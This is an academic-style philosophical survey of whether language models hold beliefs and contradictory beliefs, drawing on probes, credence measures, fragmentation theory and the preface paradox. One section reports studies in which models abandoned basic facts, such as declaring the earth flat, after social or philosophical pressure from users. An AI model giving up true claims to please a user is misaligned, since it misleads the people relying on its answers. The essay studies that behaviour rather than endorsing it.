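*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested coherence by checking whether the probabilities a probe gave for one statement in the light of another fitted its probabilities for the two statements separately. Each pair of statements had to satisfy four inequalities, and at most 0.206 percent of pairs did so in any combination of model and topic. This result is less serious than it sounds, because the test allowed almost no rounding error and the inequalities that failed most often set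 limits that were frequently close to zero already. People would presumably fail the test too, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for enough coherence to make talk of belief useful.

### Whether a model ought to be coherent

A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational. A toaster isn't irrational, because norms of rationality don't apply to it in the first place. *Are language models rational?* argues that a model trained only to predict text resembles the toaster in this respect:

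1. The standard of correctness for a state inside a model depends on what the model is supposed to do.
2. A model trained only on text is supposed to match the probabilities of that text.
3. The text contradicts itself, so matching it may require contradictory states.

On this argument, nothing is wrong with such a model if its states contradict each other. Those states aren't beliefs, because truth isn't their standard of correctness. Even a detailed world model would only be a means of predicting text, and a simpler but false one would be no worse if it predicted the text equally well. Humans differ because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions.

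Later training can change this. If it rewards truthful answers, truth becomes part of what the internal states are for, and they can become beliefs. The model then ought to avoid contradictory beliefs, since they can't all be true. Connecting a model to a camera might have the same effect, as might training it on text that people chose because it was true, but text that just happened to be true would not be enough.

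Herrmann and Levinstein would classify some of the same states differently. They ask what a state does in the model, so a state in a text-only model could meet all four standards and count as belief-like, regardless of what the model was trained to do. This seems to be enough for predicting what a model will do. A standard of correctness matters more if we want to say that the model has made a mistake, not just that its state is inconvenient for us.

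*Are language models rational?* extends its argument to degrees of belief, or credences. It proposes to measure a model's credence in p by asking "Is it the case that p?" and calculating

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)),

where as(p) is the total probability of all the replies that assent and ds(p) that of all the replies that dissent. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to assenting, 0.2 to dissenting and 0.2 to evasive replies, its credence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Because this relies on the model's answers, it can't reveal a belief that the model lies about.

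James Joyce argued that credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in p and also in not-p, although the two should add up to 1. One common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared distances from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. Whichever of the two is true, the model's inaccuracy is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The model could therefore get closer to the truth without learning anything about p. This gives a model a reason to be coherent if it aims at truth, but not if it only aims to match its training text.

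Most chatbots have had both kinds of training, which makes their contradictions hard to interpret. A model could contradict itself because it failed to be rational or because it accurately matched contradictory text. To tell which, researchers would have to control how coherent the original training text was. Hase and colleagues began to do this with partly synthetic text and found that a model's probabilities tracked the amount of incoherence in that text.

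Reasoning coherently can even make a model do worse on a task. Bayes' theorem determines how a coherent thinker should change a credence after learning something new. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* compared several ways for models to take in evidence, some nearly Bayesian and others closer to rules of thumb, and found that the rules of thumb often led to better results. The paper attributes this to errors in the models' initial probabilities, because exact reasoning from wrong assumptions can be worse than a good shortcut. So a departure from Bayes' theorem doesn't by itself show that a model lacks beliefs.

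### One number behind sixteen answers

According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs that, together with suitable desires, would make its behavior rational. On this view, if attributing those beliefs and desires to a model predicts its behavior well enough, the model has the beliefs whatever its activations look like, so looking for them inside the model is the wrong approach.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well such predictions work. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

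For every case, they asked for 16 responses in separate prompts. Three were estimates of how likely the event was, given as a number, a choice on a five-point scale and a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these was a plain question, and the other twelve used three framings with four settings each. For example, they might tell the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 10 percent, tell it that missing a case was nine times as bad as an unnecessary screening, or offer it a bet that won nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. A model that maximizes expected value should make the same decision in all three.

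Smolin and Wilder assume that one number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief about the case, lies behind all 16 responses. For each decision j, the probability of a "yes" is given by

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z)). The value of βⱼ determines how sharply the decision depends on z, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. If αⱼ = 2.2 and βⱼ = 2, this happens at z = 0.25. The model would then recommend screening about 90 percent of the time for a patient with z = 0.5, and about 10 percent of the time for one with z = 0.1. For the numerical report, they assume that the model's answers vary around z. These restrictions are important, because with a flexible enough formula for each response, a single number could encode any behavior at all.

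After fitting the formulas on some cases, they tested them on new ones. They inferred z from the three reports and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly and explained roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in responses. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the numerical report alone gave more than 90 percent of the predictive power above chance, so asking such a model for a probability was a good way to measure z.

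The formulas for the most capable models also worked on framings and domains that Smolin and Wilder had left out of the fitting. Weaker models depended more on the wording and often needed a higher z to act if the prompt presented the decision as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, for instance, switched from "no" to "yes" close to the probability the prompt specified. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of highly capable models, at least for decisions like these. They don't claim to have shown what belief is, and they note that a sceptic could accept every result.

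The worry that a system may have no unique list of beliefs applies here too. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* traces it to the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson: incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may make equally good sense of everything a system does. Smolin and Wilder's equation provides a simple illustration. Add 1.1 to logit(z) for every patient and lower αⱼ from 2.2 to 0. Each predicted decision stays the same, because

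0 + 2 · (logit(z) + 1.1) = 2.2 + 2 · logit(z).

But the threshold is 0.5 instead of 0.25. On the first description, the model recommends screening once it is 25 percent sure, as if a missed case were three times as bad as an unnecessary screening. On the second, it is 50 percent sure about the same patient and treats the two errors as equally bad. We can't tell from the decisions alone which description is right.

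Smolin and Wilder exclude the second description by assuming that the model's numerical reports equal z on average. The prompts with explicit thresholds support this assumption for the strongest models, whose decisions fit both their reports and the instructions. That leaves much less room for interpretation, but it doesn't settle what z is about. It could be the model's confidence that the patient has the disease or its estimate of what a good doctor would say. Separating these would require cases where good doctors tend to be wrong and the model has the information to do better. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* concludes that we must either find stricter constraints on interpretation or give up the view that interpretation fixes belief. Evidence from activations could supply some of those constraints if researchers found a state that varied with z and showed that altering it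 changed all 16 responses.

### Belief or acceptance

A defense lawyer can treat a client's innocence as settled throughout a trial without believing in it. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that current probes can't tell whether a model believes something or only accepts it. Like beliefs, acceptances influence what a system does, occur on many subjects and have to fit together to some degree, and many of them are true. A state could therefore meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards and still be an acceptance.

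Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances depend on the practical stakes. The lawyer will drop the assumption of innocence after the trial, when deciding whether to hire the client as a babysitter. Friedman and Duede therefore propose varying the evidence and the stakes separately and observing a model in many settings.

An experiment of this kind could use prompts that identify a mushroom as an edible species, based on either an anonymous comment or a laboratory report. The model would have to either label a photograph or plan a dinner. The experimenter would apply a truth probe to the sentence "This mushroom is edible" in each version.

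| Change to the prompt | If the model believes it | If the model only accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Better evidence, same stakes | reading moves towards "true" | reading may not change |
| Higher stakes, same evidence | reading stays the same | reading may move towards "false" |
| New task, same evidence and stakes | reading stays the same | reading may change |

The model's recommendation would not be enough to distinguish the two attitudes, because someone who is 95 percent sure that a mushroom is edible may label it "edible" and still refuse to serve it. The probe could therefore help, but only through a pattern of readings. The experiment would also need to control for topic, because a prompt about dinner may activate information about poisonous lookalikes, which would change the evidence as well as the stakes. If beliefs themselves vary with context, as defenders of fragmented belief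 hold, the last row of the table would not separate the two attitudes.

Role-play provides some related evidence. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used falsehoods that people in a past era believed. A probe that separated these from statements that were false for the era had a direction nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. A model can therefore represent what a character would endorse separately from what is true, which it would need to do if it accepted the character's opinions only for the role. But the paper concedes that its truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. The two signals differ, but the result doesn't show that one is belief and the other acceptance.

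### Basic claims under pressure

If beliefs are stable across contexts, a model that believes the earth is round shouldn't abandon that belief when a user asks it to. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for beliefs that are especially hard to give up because so much else depends on them. They chose five candidates: that the earth isn't flat, that the moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4.

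Sokol and colleagues tested eight models in late 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. The user appealed to friendship, argued that the model was merely repeating its training data, exploited earlier concessions or criticized the way the model argued, but gave no evidence against the claims. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment.

All the older models gave in, typically after three to eight turns. When asked to be "vulnerable", one version of DeepSeek Reasoner declared that the earth is flat. GPT-4o did the same and described a sun circling above us like a lamp in a vast room. Some of the newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted appeals to friendship but gave in to more philosophical arguments. They first conceded that they couldn't justify their own reasoning, then extended this concession to particular facts.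 None of them took the obvious option of keeping the claim while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument.

Sokol and colleagues conclude that these claims didn't function as core beliefs under the conditions they tested. The study can't establish how easily the models give way, because one failure in five runs was enough to count. It included no human participants and measured only what the models said. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical answers, but a model could play along without saying so. Appeals to friendship change the stakes of a conversation but provide no evidence about the earth, so a model that yields to them may be accepting a claim, or only saying it, without changing its belief. Applying a truth probe when a model gives way, as they suggest for future work, would help show whether its belief has changed.

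Less elaborate pressure can also change a model's answers. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) found that models could give the same answer to a question every time and still change it after mild interference from the context. Answers held up better when they were consistent with the model's answers to related questions. Repeating a question is therefore a poor test of belief, and coherence across related answers seems useful for predicting which answers will last.

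### How little a belief can require

People often cite failures like these to argue against attributing minds to language models. If a student did well on one teacher's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's, we would suspect that the student had memorized answers or cheated. Similarly, if a model's apparent beliefs disappear when the wording or the social pressure changes, perhaps it never had beliefs.

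In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply that the inference works only if no other explanation of the failure is equally good. Some models have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but this may be because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, which is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. People also fail in systematic ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" although they know that the story is about Noah, and we don't conclude from this that they have no beliefs about the Bible.

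This reply could excuse too much if any failure counted as a lapse. It is convincing for the letters because tokenization independently explains that failure and predicts others like it. Nobody has yet explained as specifically why a model first defends arithmetic and then gives it up.

Another argument applies the earlier objection from the training goal to beliefs instead of content. Grzankowski and colleagues think that neither argument is decisive and that both tend to assume what they are meant to prove. They propose treating people's ordinary habit of attributing mental states as a reasonable starting point that evidence can overturn, but only for states we can understand in undemanding terms, such as knowledge, belief and desire. They recommend much more caution about conscious experience. On this view, a model's beliefs, like a dog's, need not work like ours.

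Undemanding definitions usually describe belief by its function. Sokol and colleagues asked only whether a model endorses a claim, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. Mendozza and Søgaard likewise argue that their results support attributing beliefs to models on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Researchers can test whether a model meets these definitions without first settling whether models are conscious or understand anything.

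The disadvantage is that they make contradictory beliefs easier to attribute. Suppose the model in the BBC case answers "New York", defends the answer, and infers that the French president works there. On Sokol and colleagues' definition, it believes for the moment that New York is the capital. If in a new conversation it says "Paris" and sends a tourist to the embassies there, it also believes that Paris is the capital. If a belief had to stay the same across contexts, only the belief about Paris would count. Whether the model has contradictory beliefs therefore depends partly on how stable a state must be to count as a belief.

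## What it takes for two contents to conflict

Suppose the model in the BBC case expresses one belief when it answers "New York", and a truth probe that returns "false" detects another. The model contradicts itself only if the contents of the two beliefs conflict, meaning they can't both be true. If propositions are sets of possible worlds, two propositions conflict when no world belongs to both.

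Contradictories, such as a proposition and its denial, can't both be true or both be false. Contraries can't both be true either, but they can both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dog, which can't be both black and white but can be neither.

| Pair | Both true? | Both false? | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York is the capital of France / New York is not the capital of France | impossible | impossible | contradictories |
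| New York is the capital of France / Paris is the capital of France | impossible | possible | contraries |
| According to the BBC, New York is the capital of France / New York is not the capital of France | possible | possible | no conflict |

A model that represents "Paris is the capital of France" as false need not represent "New York is the capital of France" as true. It might represent Lyon as the capital, or no city at all. The two sentences conflict only because "the capital" implies that there is just one. South Africa has more than one capital, so a model can represent both Pretoria and Cape Town as capitals without error.

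### Competition, change and degrees of belief

Two representations compete when they promote different outputs. After "She drove home in her", representations of the words "car" and "automobile" compete for the next token even though the words mean the same thing. Contents that conflict, meanwhile, can promote the same output. The belief that Warsaw is Poland's capital conflicts with the belief that Kraków is, but both support the answer "yes" to "Is the capital of Poland in Poland?" Evidence that one state suppresses the word another promotes is therefore evidence that the two states compete, but it doesn't establish whether their contents conflict.

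A change of mind involves conflicting contents but no contradiction at any one time. Someone who believes that a shop is open, finds the door locked and concludes that the shop is closed has learned something. However, Andy Egan notes in *Fragmented Models of Belief* that sometimes no plausible response to evidence could have led from the earlier belief to the later one. If a person says "open", then "closed", then "open" again without learning anything in between, changes of mind are a poor explanation.

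Degrees of belief complicate the definition of conflict because anyone unsure about p has some confidence in both p and not-p. A credence of 0.5 in each is coherent, but 0.6 in each, as in the earlier example, is incoherent if one subject holds both. Someone who treated those credences as fair prices would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if p is true and 60 cents for another worth a dollar if p is false, spending $1.20 to get back $1 either way.

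If one person has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and another has 0.3, they differ without contradicting each other. Each can be coherent, with credences of 0.4 and 0.7 respectively that it will stay dry, and they may have seen different forecasts. But if one person claims that a bent coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads and another claims the chance is 0.3, they contradict each other, because the chance can't be both. So to tell whether two probabilities conflict, we need to know whether they measure confidence or are part of what someone is confident about.

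### Hard cases

A user tells a chatbot that the Nile is in South America. As in the BBC case, the chatbot can consistently represent both that the Nile is there according to the user and that it isn't there, because "according to the user" turns a claim about the Nile into a claim about the user. Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* discusses truth "according to a corpus", where the corpus may be someone's beliefs, an encyclopedia or a work of fiction. If the user later denies that the Nile is in South America, the chatbot can truly report both statements, and only the user has contradicted themselves. The first report would conflict with the claim that the user never said the Nile was in South America.

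Fiction works the same way, except that people usually leave out "according to the story". Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr. Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one book and in the leg in another. A reader can believe, without contradiction, that the wound is in Watson's shoulder according to the first book and in his leg according to the second. The reader would have contradictory beliefs only if they took Watson for a real person with a single wound.

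A believer may be unable to detect a conflict that arises from two names for one thing. Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both the planet Venus. Someone who doesn't know this might believe that Hesperus is a planet and that Phosphorus is not. If the names simply refer to Venus, these beliefs can't both be true, but the person's mistake is about astronomy, and thinking harder about logic would not reveal it. If the names instead stand for descriptions, such as "the bright object in the evening sky", both contents could have been true if the descriptions had fit different objects. Either way, it would be unfair to call the person irrational, so conflicting beliefs are not always a failure of reason.

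Philosophers often handle such cases by distinguishing what a thought is about from its mode of presentation, the way the thinker thinks of it. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, suggest treating a mode of presentation as a condition under which someone has access to the information. For example, someone might recall that Venus is a planet when they see it in the evening but not when they see it in the morning. Modes of presentation also matter for any mechanism that searches for contradictions by their form. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, construe consistency mainly in terms of form but point out that beliefs consistent in form might still have inconsistent contents. A search for pairs of the form "A" and "not A" would miss "Hesperus is a planet" and "Phosphorus is not a planet".

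Sentences containing "here" or "now" can appear to conflict when they don't. "It is raining here", said in Paris, is compatible with "It is not raining here", said in London at the same moment. It conflicts with "It is not raining in Paris", although those two sentences look less alike. Similarly, an article from 2021 may say that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo and one from 2024 that they took place in Paris, and both were right when they appeared. *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis, 1979) treats the contents of beliefs about one's own place in the world as properties that believers ascribe to themselves. On that view, two people can share the content *being somewhere rainy* although only one of them is right. To tell whether two such contents conflict, one has to compare them for the same person at the same time.

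Ambiguous words can mislead in a similar way. "New York has more than 15 million inhabitants" is true of the state and false of the city. Lewis describes such sentences as true on one disambiguation and false on another. If a model marks the sentence as true in one context and false in another, its representation of the name may refer to the state in one and the city in the other.

If two contents conflict whenever they can't be true together, an impossible content, such as that some circle is square, conflicts with every content, even that Paris is in France. It seems better to keep this definition and add a test for such cases than to require that each content be possible on its own, because that requirement would exclude "Seven is even" and "Seven is odd", which surely contradict each other. The added test, used when either content is impossible, is whether the two ascribe incompatible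 properties to the same thing. The contents about seven do, but those about the circle and Paris don't. This test requires contents to have parts, because if they were only sets of possible worlds, all impossible contents would be the same empty set.

Believing one impossible content also differs from having two conflicting beliefs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum leave open whether anyone can have a single belief with an inconsistent content, but they think people have many pairs of opposed beliefs.

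### Can anyone believe a contradiction?

In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, a result known as explosion. For example:

1. New York is the capital of France.
2. Therefore, New York is the capital of France or pigs can fly.
3. New York is not the capital of France.
4. Therefore, pigs can fly.

Any other sentence could replace "pigs can fly", so if people believed everything that followed from their beliefs, anyone with contradictory beliefs would believe every proposition. Such beliefs couldn't guide action, because they would support every option and its opposite. Since people's beliefs do guide their actions, the argument goes, no one has contradictory beliefs.

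The argument depends on the false assumption that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone can accept the axioms of a mathematical theory without believing all its theorems. But this reply is incomplete, because people do draw many simple inferences, and the four steps above are simple. Something must usually stop people from combining the first sentence with the third.

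The philosophers Richard Routley and Graham Priest give a more radical reply, which is to change the logic. They hold that some sentences may be both true and false. If the first sentence is both, then the second and third are true even when pigs can't fly, so the step to the fourth can lead from truth to falsehood. Lewis rejects this reply because he thinks no truth could have a true negation, though he concedes that he can't defend this without relying on what Routley and Priest question. If they are right, contradictories can sometimes both be true and the definition of conflict needs exceptions, though cases such as France's capital would hardly be among them.

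Donald Davidson argues that what makes a state a particular belief is partly its connections to other beliefs and to action. Someone who believes that a piece of ice is melting must have many true beliefs about ice, water and cold. If someone says it is about to rain and wants to stay dry, but does nothing to avoid getting wet, we start to doubt that they believe it. A contradiction breaks such connections. Bendaña and Mandelbaum ask how you would keep clean if you believed that your bathtub both was and wasn't full of snakes. The more contradictions we attribute to someone, the less reason we have to attribute any particular belief to them.

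Davidson did not conclude that contradictory beliefs are impossible. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (2004), he distinguishes accepting a contradictory proposition from accepting each of two contradictory propositions separately. Elsewhere, he discusses a man who deceives himself about going bald. The following descriptions of the man are easy to confuse:

- He believes that he is bald.
- He believes that he is not bald.
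- He believes that he is bald and not bald.
- He does not believe that he is bald.

Davidson accepts the first two descriptions and rejects the other two. The man avoids certain mirrors because he believes he is bald, and avoiding them helps him believe that he isn't. Nothing he could do would justify attributing to him the obvious contradiction in the third description. The fourth description contradicts the first, so anyone who asserted both would contradict themselves rather than describe a contradiction in the man. A two-class probe creates the same risk of confusion, since its "false" may mean only "not true".

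To explain how the man keeps the two beliefs apart, Davidson divides the mind into partly independent structures, each more consistent than the whole. John Heil objected that this picture is implausible and that there are other ways to explain irrationality. Amen defends Davidson against Heil in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*.

Even with this division, Davidson needs a great deal of consistency overall. O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, imagines a community whose members feel morally obliged to believe whatever they are told and so contradict themselves on many subjects. O'Brien argues that we could still understand them, because we know their situation and their moral code. A defender of Davidson might answer that they accept what they hear out of politeness, without believing it. To decide, we would have to see whether they still relied on a claim when no one was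 there to offend.

Tarnowski distinguishes two readings of the principle that one mind can't hold contradictory beliefs. It may describe how minds are, or it may be a rule for attributing beliefs, on the grounds that we attribute them because doing so is useful and a contradictory attribution would be useless. The second reading gives a more modest reason to avoid attributing contradictions, since it allows exceptions when a contradictory description predicts behavior better than a consistent one.

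### Lewis's street and railroad

Lewis had three beliefs about Princeton that could not all be true, although any two of them could. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. The first two beliefs together put the street and the tracks at least 50 degrees apart, which contradicts the third. Someone who compared the beliefs only in pairs would miss the conflict.

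Lewis's explanation is that his beliefs were fragmented. One fragment contained the belief about the street, another the belief about the railroad, and both contained the belief that the street and the railroad were parallel. He acted on different fragments in different situations. Each fragment was consistent, but the first implied that the railroad ran roughly east–west, which contradicted the second. When Lewis put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran northeast–southwest.

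On this account, a proposition is true according to someone's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. Lewis believed each of the three claims but not their conjunction, because no fragment implied it. This also blocks explosion without changing classical logic. If "New York is the capital of France" belongs to one fragment and its denial to another, no fragment contains both premises of the argument about flying pigs. Lewis thinks fragments also explain how people tolerate inconsistent theories and stories. For instance, readers don't conclude from the inconsistent accounts of Watson's wound that everything is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories.

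Andy Egan argues that a single inconsistent set of beliefs would not explain what Lewis did. Egan imagines that Lewis, if asked which way was north, would point across the road on Nassau Street but along the tracks on the train. This behavior fits two consistent maps that he uses in different places. Someone using one inconsistent map might choose directions at random or give up. Egan adopts Seth Yalcin's comparison of a mind with several maps to an atlas, from which the believer selects a page.

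Fragments can also differ without conflicting. In an example from Elga and Rayo, Jack can't remember the name of the person in apartment 23-H. But if someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately answers that she lives in 23-H. The information is available to him for one question but not the other, and none of his fragments represents her as living anywhere else.

Elga and Rayo represent such minds with access tables, which list what information guides a person under each condition. In their example, a witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of lineups but confidently helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. The witness isn't merely uncertain, because an uncertain person would hesitate. It also isn't enough to say the witness believes both that the culprit had a beard and that he didn't, since that would be equally true of a second witness with the opposite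 habits.

| Task | First witness | Second witness |
|---|---|---|
| Lineup | bearded | beardless |
| Sketch | beardless | bearded |

Two fragments can guide behavior at the same time. Robert Stalnaker described a chess player who plays shrewdly but can't explain good strategy. In Egan's version, the man plays an excellent game while sincerely giving terrible advice to people at other boards. One set of beliefs explains his moves and another explains his advice, so a theory of fragments has to specify what kind of behavior each fragment guides, and in what situations.

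The entries in an access table can also be degrees of belief. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo represent a single state of mind by a family of credence functions, each tied to a different choice. Someone might have credences of 0.6 in p and 0.4 in not-p for one choice, and 0.3 and 0.7 for another. Each pair is coherent because it adds up to 1. But a researcher who measured p for the first choice and not-p for the second would get 0.6 and 0.7, which add up to 1.3. To show that a single fragment is incoherent, the researcher would have to measure both credences for the same choice.

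These philosophers don't all agree on whether a fragmented person believes both sides. For Stalnaker and Lewis, someone believes whatever at least one of their belief states implies, so the witness believes that the culprit had a beard and also believes that he didn't. Elga and Rayo attribute an ordinary belief only if the access table predicts enough of the behavior that people normally associate with it. By that standard, the witness may have conflicting information but neither belief. The same behavior can therefore support the claim that a system "believes both" under one rule and not under the other.

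Bendaña and Mandelbaum treat fragments as real divisions in how the mind stores information. In their theory, the mind tries to remove a contradiction within a fragment but need not do so when the contradiction is between fragments. Part of their evidence comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food, and then hears the bell without food in a second room until it stops salivating. Back in the first room, it salivates at the bell again without new training. The effect can survive as many as 160 trials without food. This suggests the later training left the original association intact. But an association between a bell and food may not be a belief, and the theory also needs many similar results from human reasoning.

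Conflicting fragments can persist only if new evidence doesn't reach all of them. As Egan points out, if every fragment took in everything a person learned, the fragments would become more and more alike. So if correcting one fragment leaves another unchanged, that is a good sign that the two are separate.

### The preface paradox

Inconsistency sometimes seems to be a sign of good judgment. *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* (Lai, 2025) discusses a version of a puzzle that David Makinson published in 1965. Anna writes a history book and, after years of study, believes every claim in it. Because she knows that people make mistakes, she writes in the preface that the book contains at least one false claim, and she believes that too. Each belief seems reasonable, but they can't all be true.

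Suppose the book contains 300 claims, and Anna has a credence of 0.99 in each and treats possible errors as independent. Her credence that all of them are true should then be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, and her credence that there is at least one error should be about 0.95. These credences are coherent, so both attitudes make sense. The inconsistency appears only when we turn each high credence into a plain belief and require all 301 beliefs to be true together. Any 300 of them could be true together, so no single claim in the book conflicts with the preface.

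Peter Klein concluded that it can be reasonable to believe each member of a large inconsistent set, and that doing so shows openness to new evidence. Lai thinks Anna's beliefs are consistent after all. Lai argues that if her beliefs are fragmented, the demand for consistency across all of them doesn't apply to her, and that if they form a unified whole, with every claim and its justification in mind, she has no good reason to believe the preface.

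Neither half of this argument is convincing. Excusing Anna from a demand for consistency doesn't make her beliefs consistent. Even if she could keep the whole book in mind, she could still know that careful historians regularly make mistakes they can't see. Lai replies that taking such possibilities seriously would lead to scepticism about almost everything, but a credence of 0.99 in each claim already allows for error and is hardly scepticism.

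Fragmentation may also be reasonable. Egan compares two people whose evidence strongly supports p. The first consistently believes not-p, while the second has one fragment that contains p and another that suspends judgment. The second person is less unified but responds better to the evidence. Egan also argues that it can help to keep beliefs from an unreliable source separate, so that they don't affect the person's other beliefs through inference.

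The size of the set therefore matters to researchers who look for contradictions. If a system has thousands of fallible beliefs, they almost certainly cannot all be true, and this is no more alarming than Anna's preface. A conflict between two confident beliefs about the same simple fact is more serious.

### Too many fragments

If a theorist can add a fragment whenever someone's behavior changes, no behavior could count against the theory. If a person answered ten questions about a town in no recognizable pattern, ten fragments, one for each question, would fit the answers perfectly but would not predict the answer to an eleventh. Lewis's two fragments, by contrast, predict how he would give directions to a stranger, draw a map or choose a seat on the shady side of the train.

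Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, thinks this problem affects even the simple cases. Fragmentationists say that a belief guides behavior when its fragment is active. But if "active" only means that the fragment's beliefs are guiding behavior, this explanation is circular. If psychologists discover when people use each belief, their findings explain the behavior and the fragments add nothing. Norby also doubts that beliefs come in stable groups. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of what they know about octopuses but not about spiders, although the same memory system stores both.

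Norby's other objection is that appealing to fragments can't distinguish belief from acceptance. Suppose you tell a friend that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. The friend knows that the tooth isn't gold but talks as if it were, to keep the conversation moving. During the conversation, the friend behaves as they would if their active fragment contained the belief that the tooth is gold.

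Fragmentationists have answered the first objection in two ways. Elga and Rayo want the conditions in an access table to be fine enough to capture the person's behavior but coarse enough to describe it systematically, and they leave open how the brain produces it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum instead look for evidence of separate storage, which would exist even if a person's behavior never revealed it. Their approach answers Norby more directly, because it gives "active" a meaning that doesn't depend on the behavior to be explained. But they must then find groups of beliefs that people retrieve, combine and revise together, and Norby's octopus example suggests that such groups may be rare. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another explanation of limited access to information, the difficulty of processing it. Someone with an ordinary phone book has all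 the information needed to find the owner of a given number, but may need hours to search it. The processing required explains this difficulty without any need to divide the phone book into fragments.

In the gold tooth case, a change of situation would show that the friend accepts the claim without believing it. If the police asked for a description of the thief, the friend would leave out the gold. This test helps only if there are limits on how narrow a believer's fragment can be. Otherwise, a fragmentationist could always say that the friend has a separate fragment for talking to the police.

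### Five conditions for a real conflict

The hard cases and the theory of fragments suggest a test for any system, whether a person, an animal or a language model. Two states conflict as beliefs only if they meet all of the following conditions.

| Condition | A case that fails it |
|---|---|
| Same proposition: one state affirms it, and the other denies it or rules it out | "According to the user, the Nile is in South America" and "The Nile is not in South America" |
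| Same attitude: both states are beliefs | A lawyer accepts a client's innocence in court but believes the client is guilty |
| Same subject: one believer has both | Two witnesses describe the thief differently |
| Same time: the believer has both at once | Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street before and after he corrected them |
| In use: each content guides what the believer does | Someone memorizes a false sentence in a language they don't understand |

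For inconsistent sets of three or more beliefs, it helps to apply the first condition to what the fragments imply. Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railroad are compatible on their own. But the fragment he used on Nassau Street implied that the railroad ran roughly east-west, and the one he used on the train implied that it did not.

The condition about time is met if, over a single period, the believer is disposed to rely on one content in some circumstances and on the other in different ones. It can't require both contents to be active at the same moment, because conflicting fragments may never be active together. An experimenter can check for both dispositions by testing the first situation, then the second, then the first again, without providing new evidence about the question. If the original answer returns, as the dog's response did in the first room, the second answer probably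 didn't replace it.

The subject is obvious in Lewis's case but much less so for a language model, where the candidates include the weights and a single conversation.

To show that a content is in use, we have to find behavior that depends on it in the way we would expect from its truth conditions. If the witness draws beardless faces only because beards are hard to draw, the sketch doesn't depend on any belief about the culprit. But if the witness also crosses the street to avoid a fat, beardless stranger, and still picks bearded men out of lineups, then the content that the culprit has a beard and the content that he doesn't are both guiding the witness's actions.

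## Competing answers inside one model

In the BBC case, two answers seem to be present in one model at once. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues developed a way to measure how strongly each is present while the model reasons towards a final answer. They wanted to test a proposed indicator of consciousness, which requires an agent to be guided by its beliefs and to monitor them. They stress that meeting it wouldn't prove that a model is conscious.

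### Turning activations into text

Their method uses Patchscopes, a technique in which a model puts one of its own activations into words. The researchers save an activation while the model is answering a question. They then run the model on an unrelated prompt in which its reply begins "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and replace the activation for "x" with the saved one. If the model then mentions Paris, the saved activation scores 1 for Paris, and 0 otherwise. They insert each activation at several layers and score it 1 if any attempt succeeds.

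The "belief dominance" of Paris is the average of these scores over the layers and tokens of the model's reasoning,

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) · Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢˡ, b),

where g is the reasoning, |g| its number of tokens, L the number of layers, and ψ the score of 0 or 1 for concept b. In practice, the researchers used about a quarter of the layers and only those tokens from which they could decode at least one of the two answers. Suppose this leaves 50 tokens and 20 layers, or 1,000 activations. If 600 of them yield "Paris" and 150 yield "New York", the two scores are 0.60 and 0.15, and the difference is 0.45 in favor of Paris.

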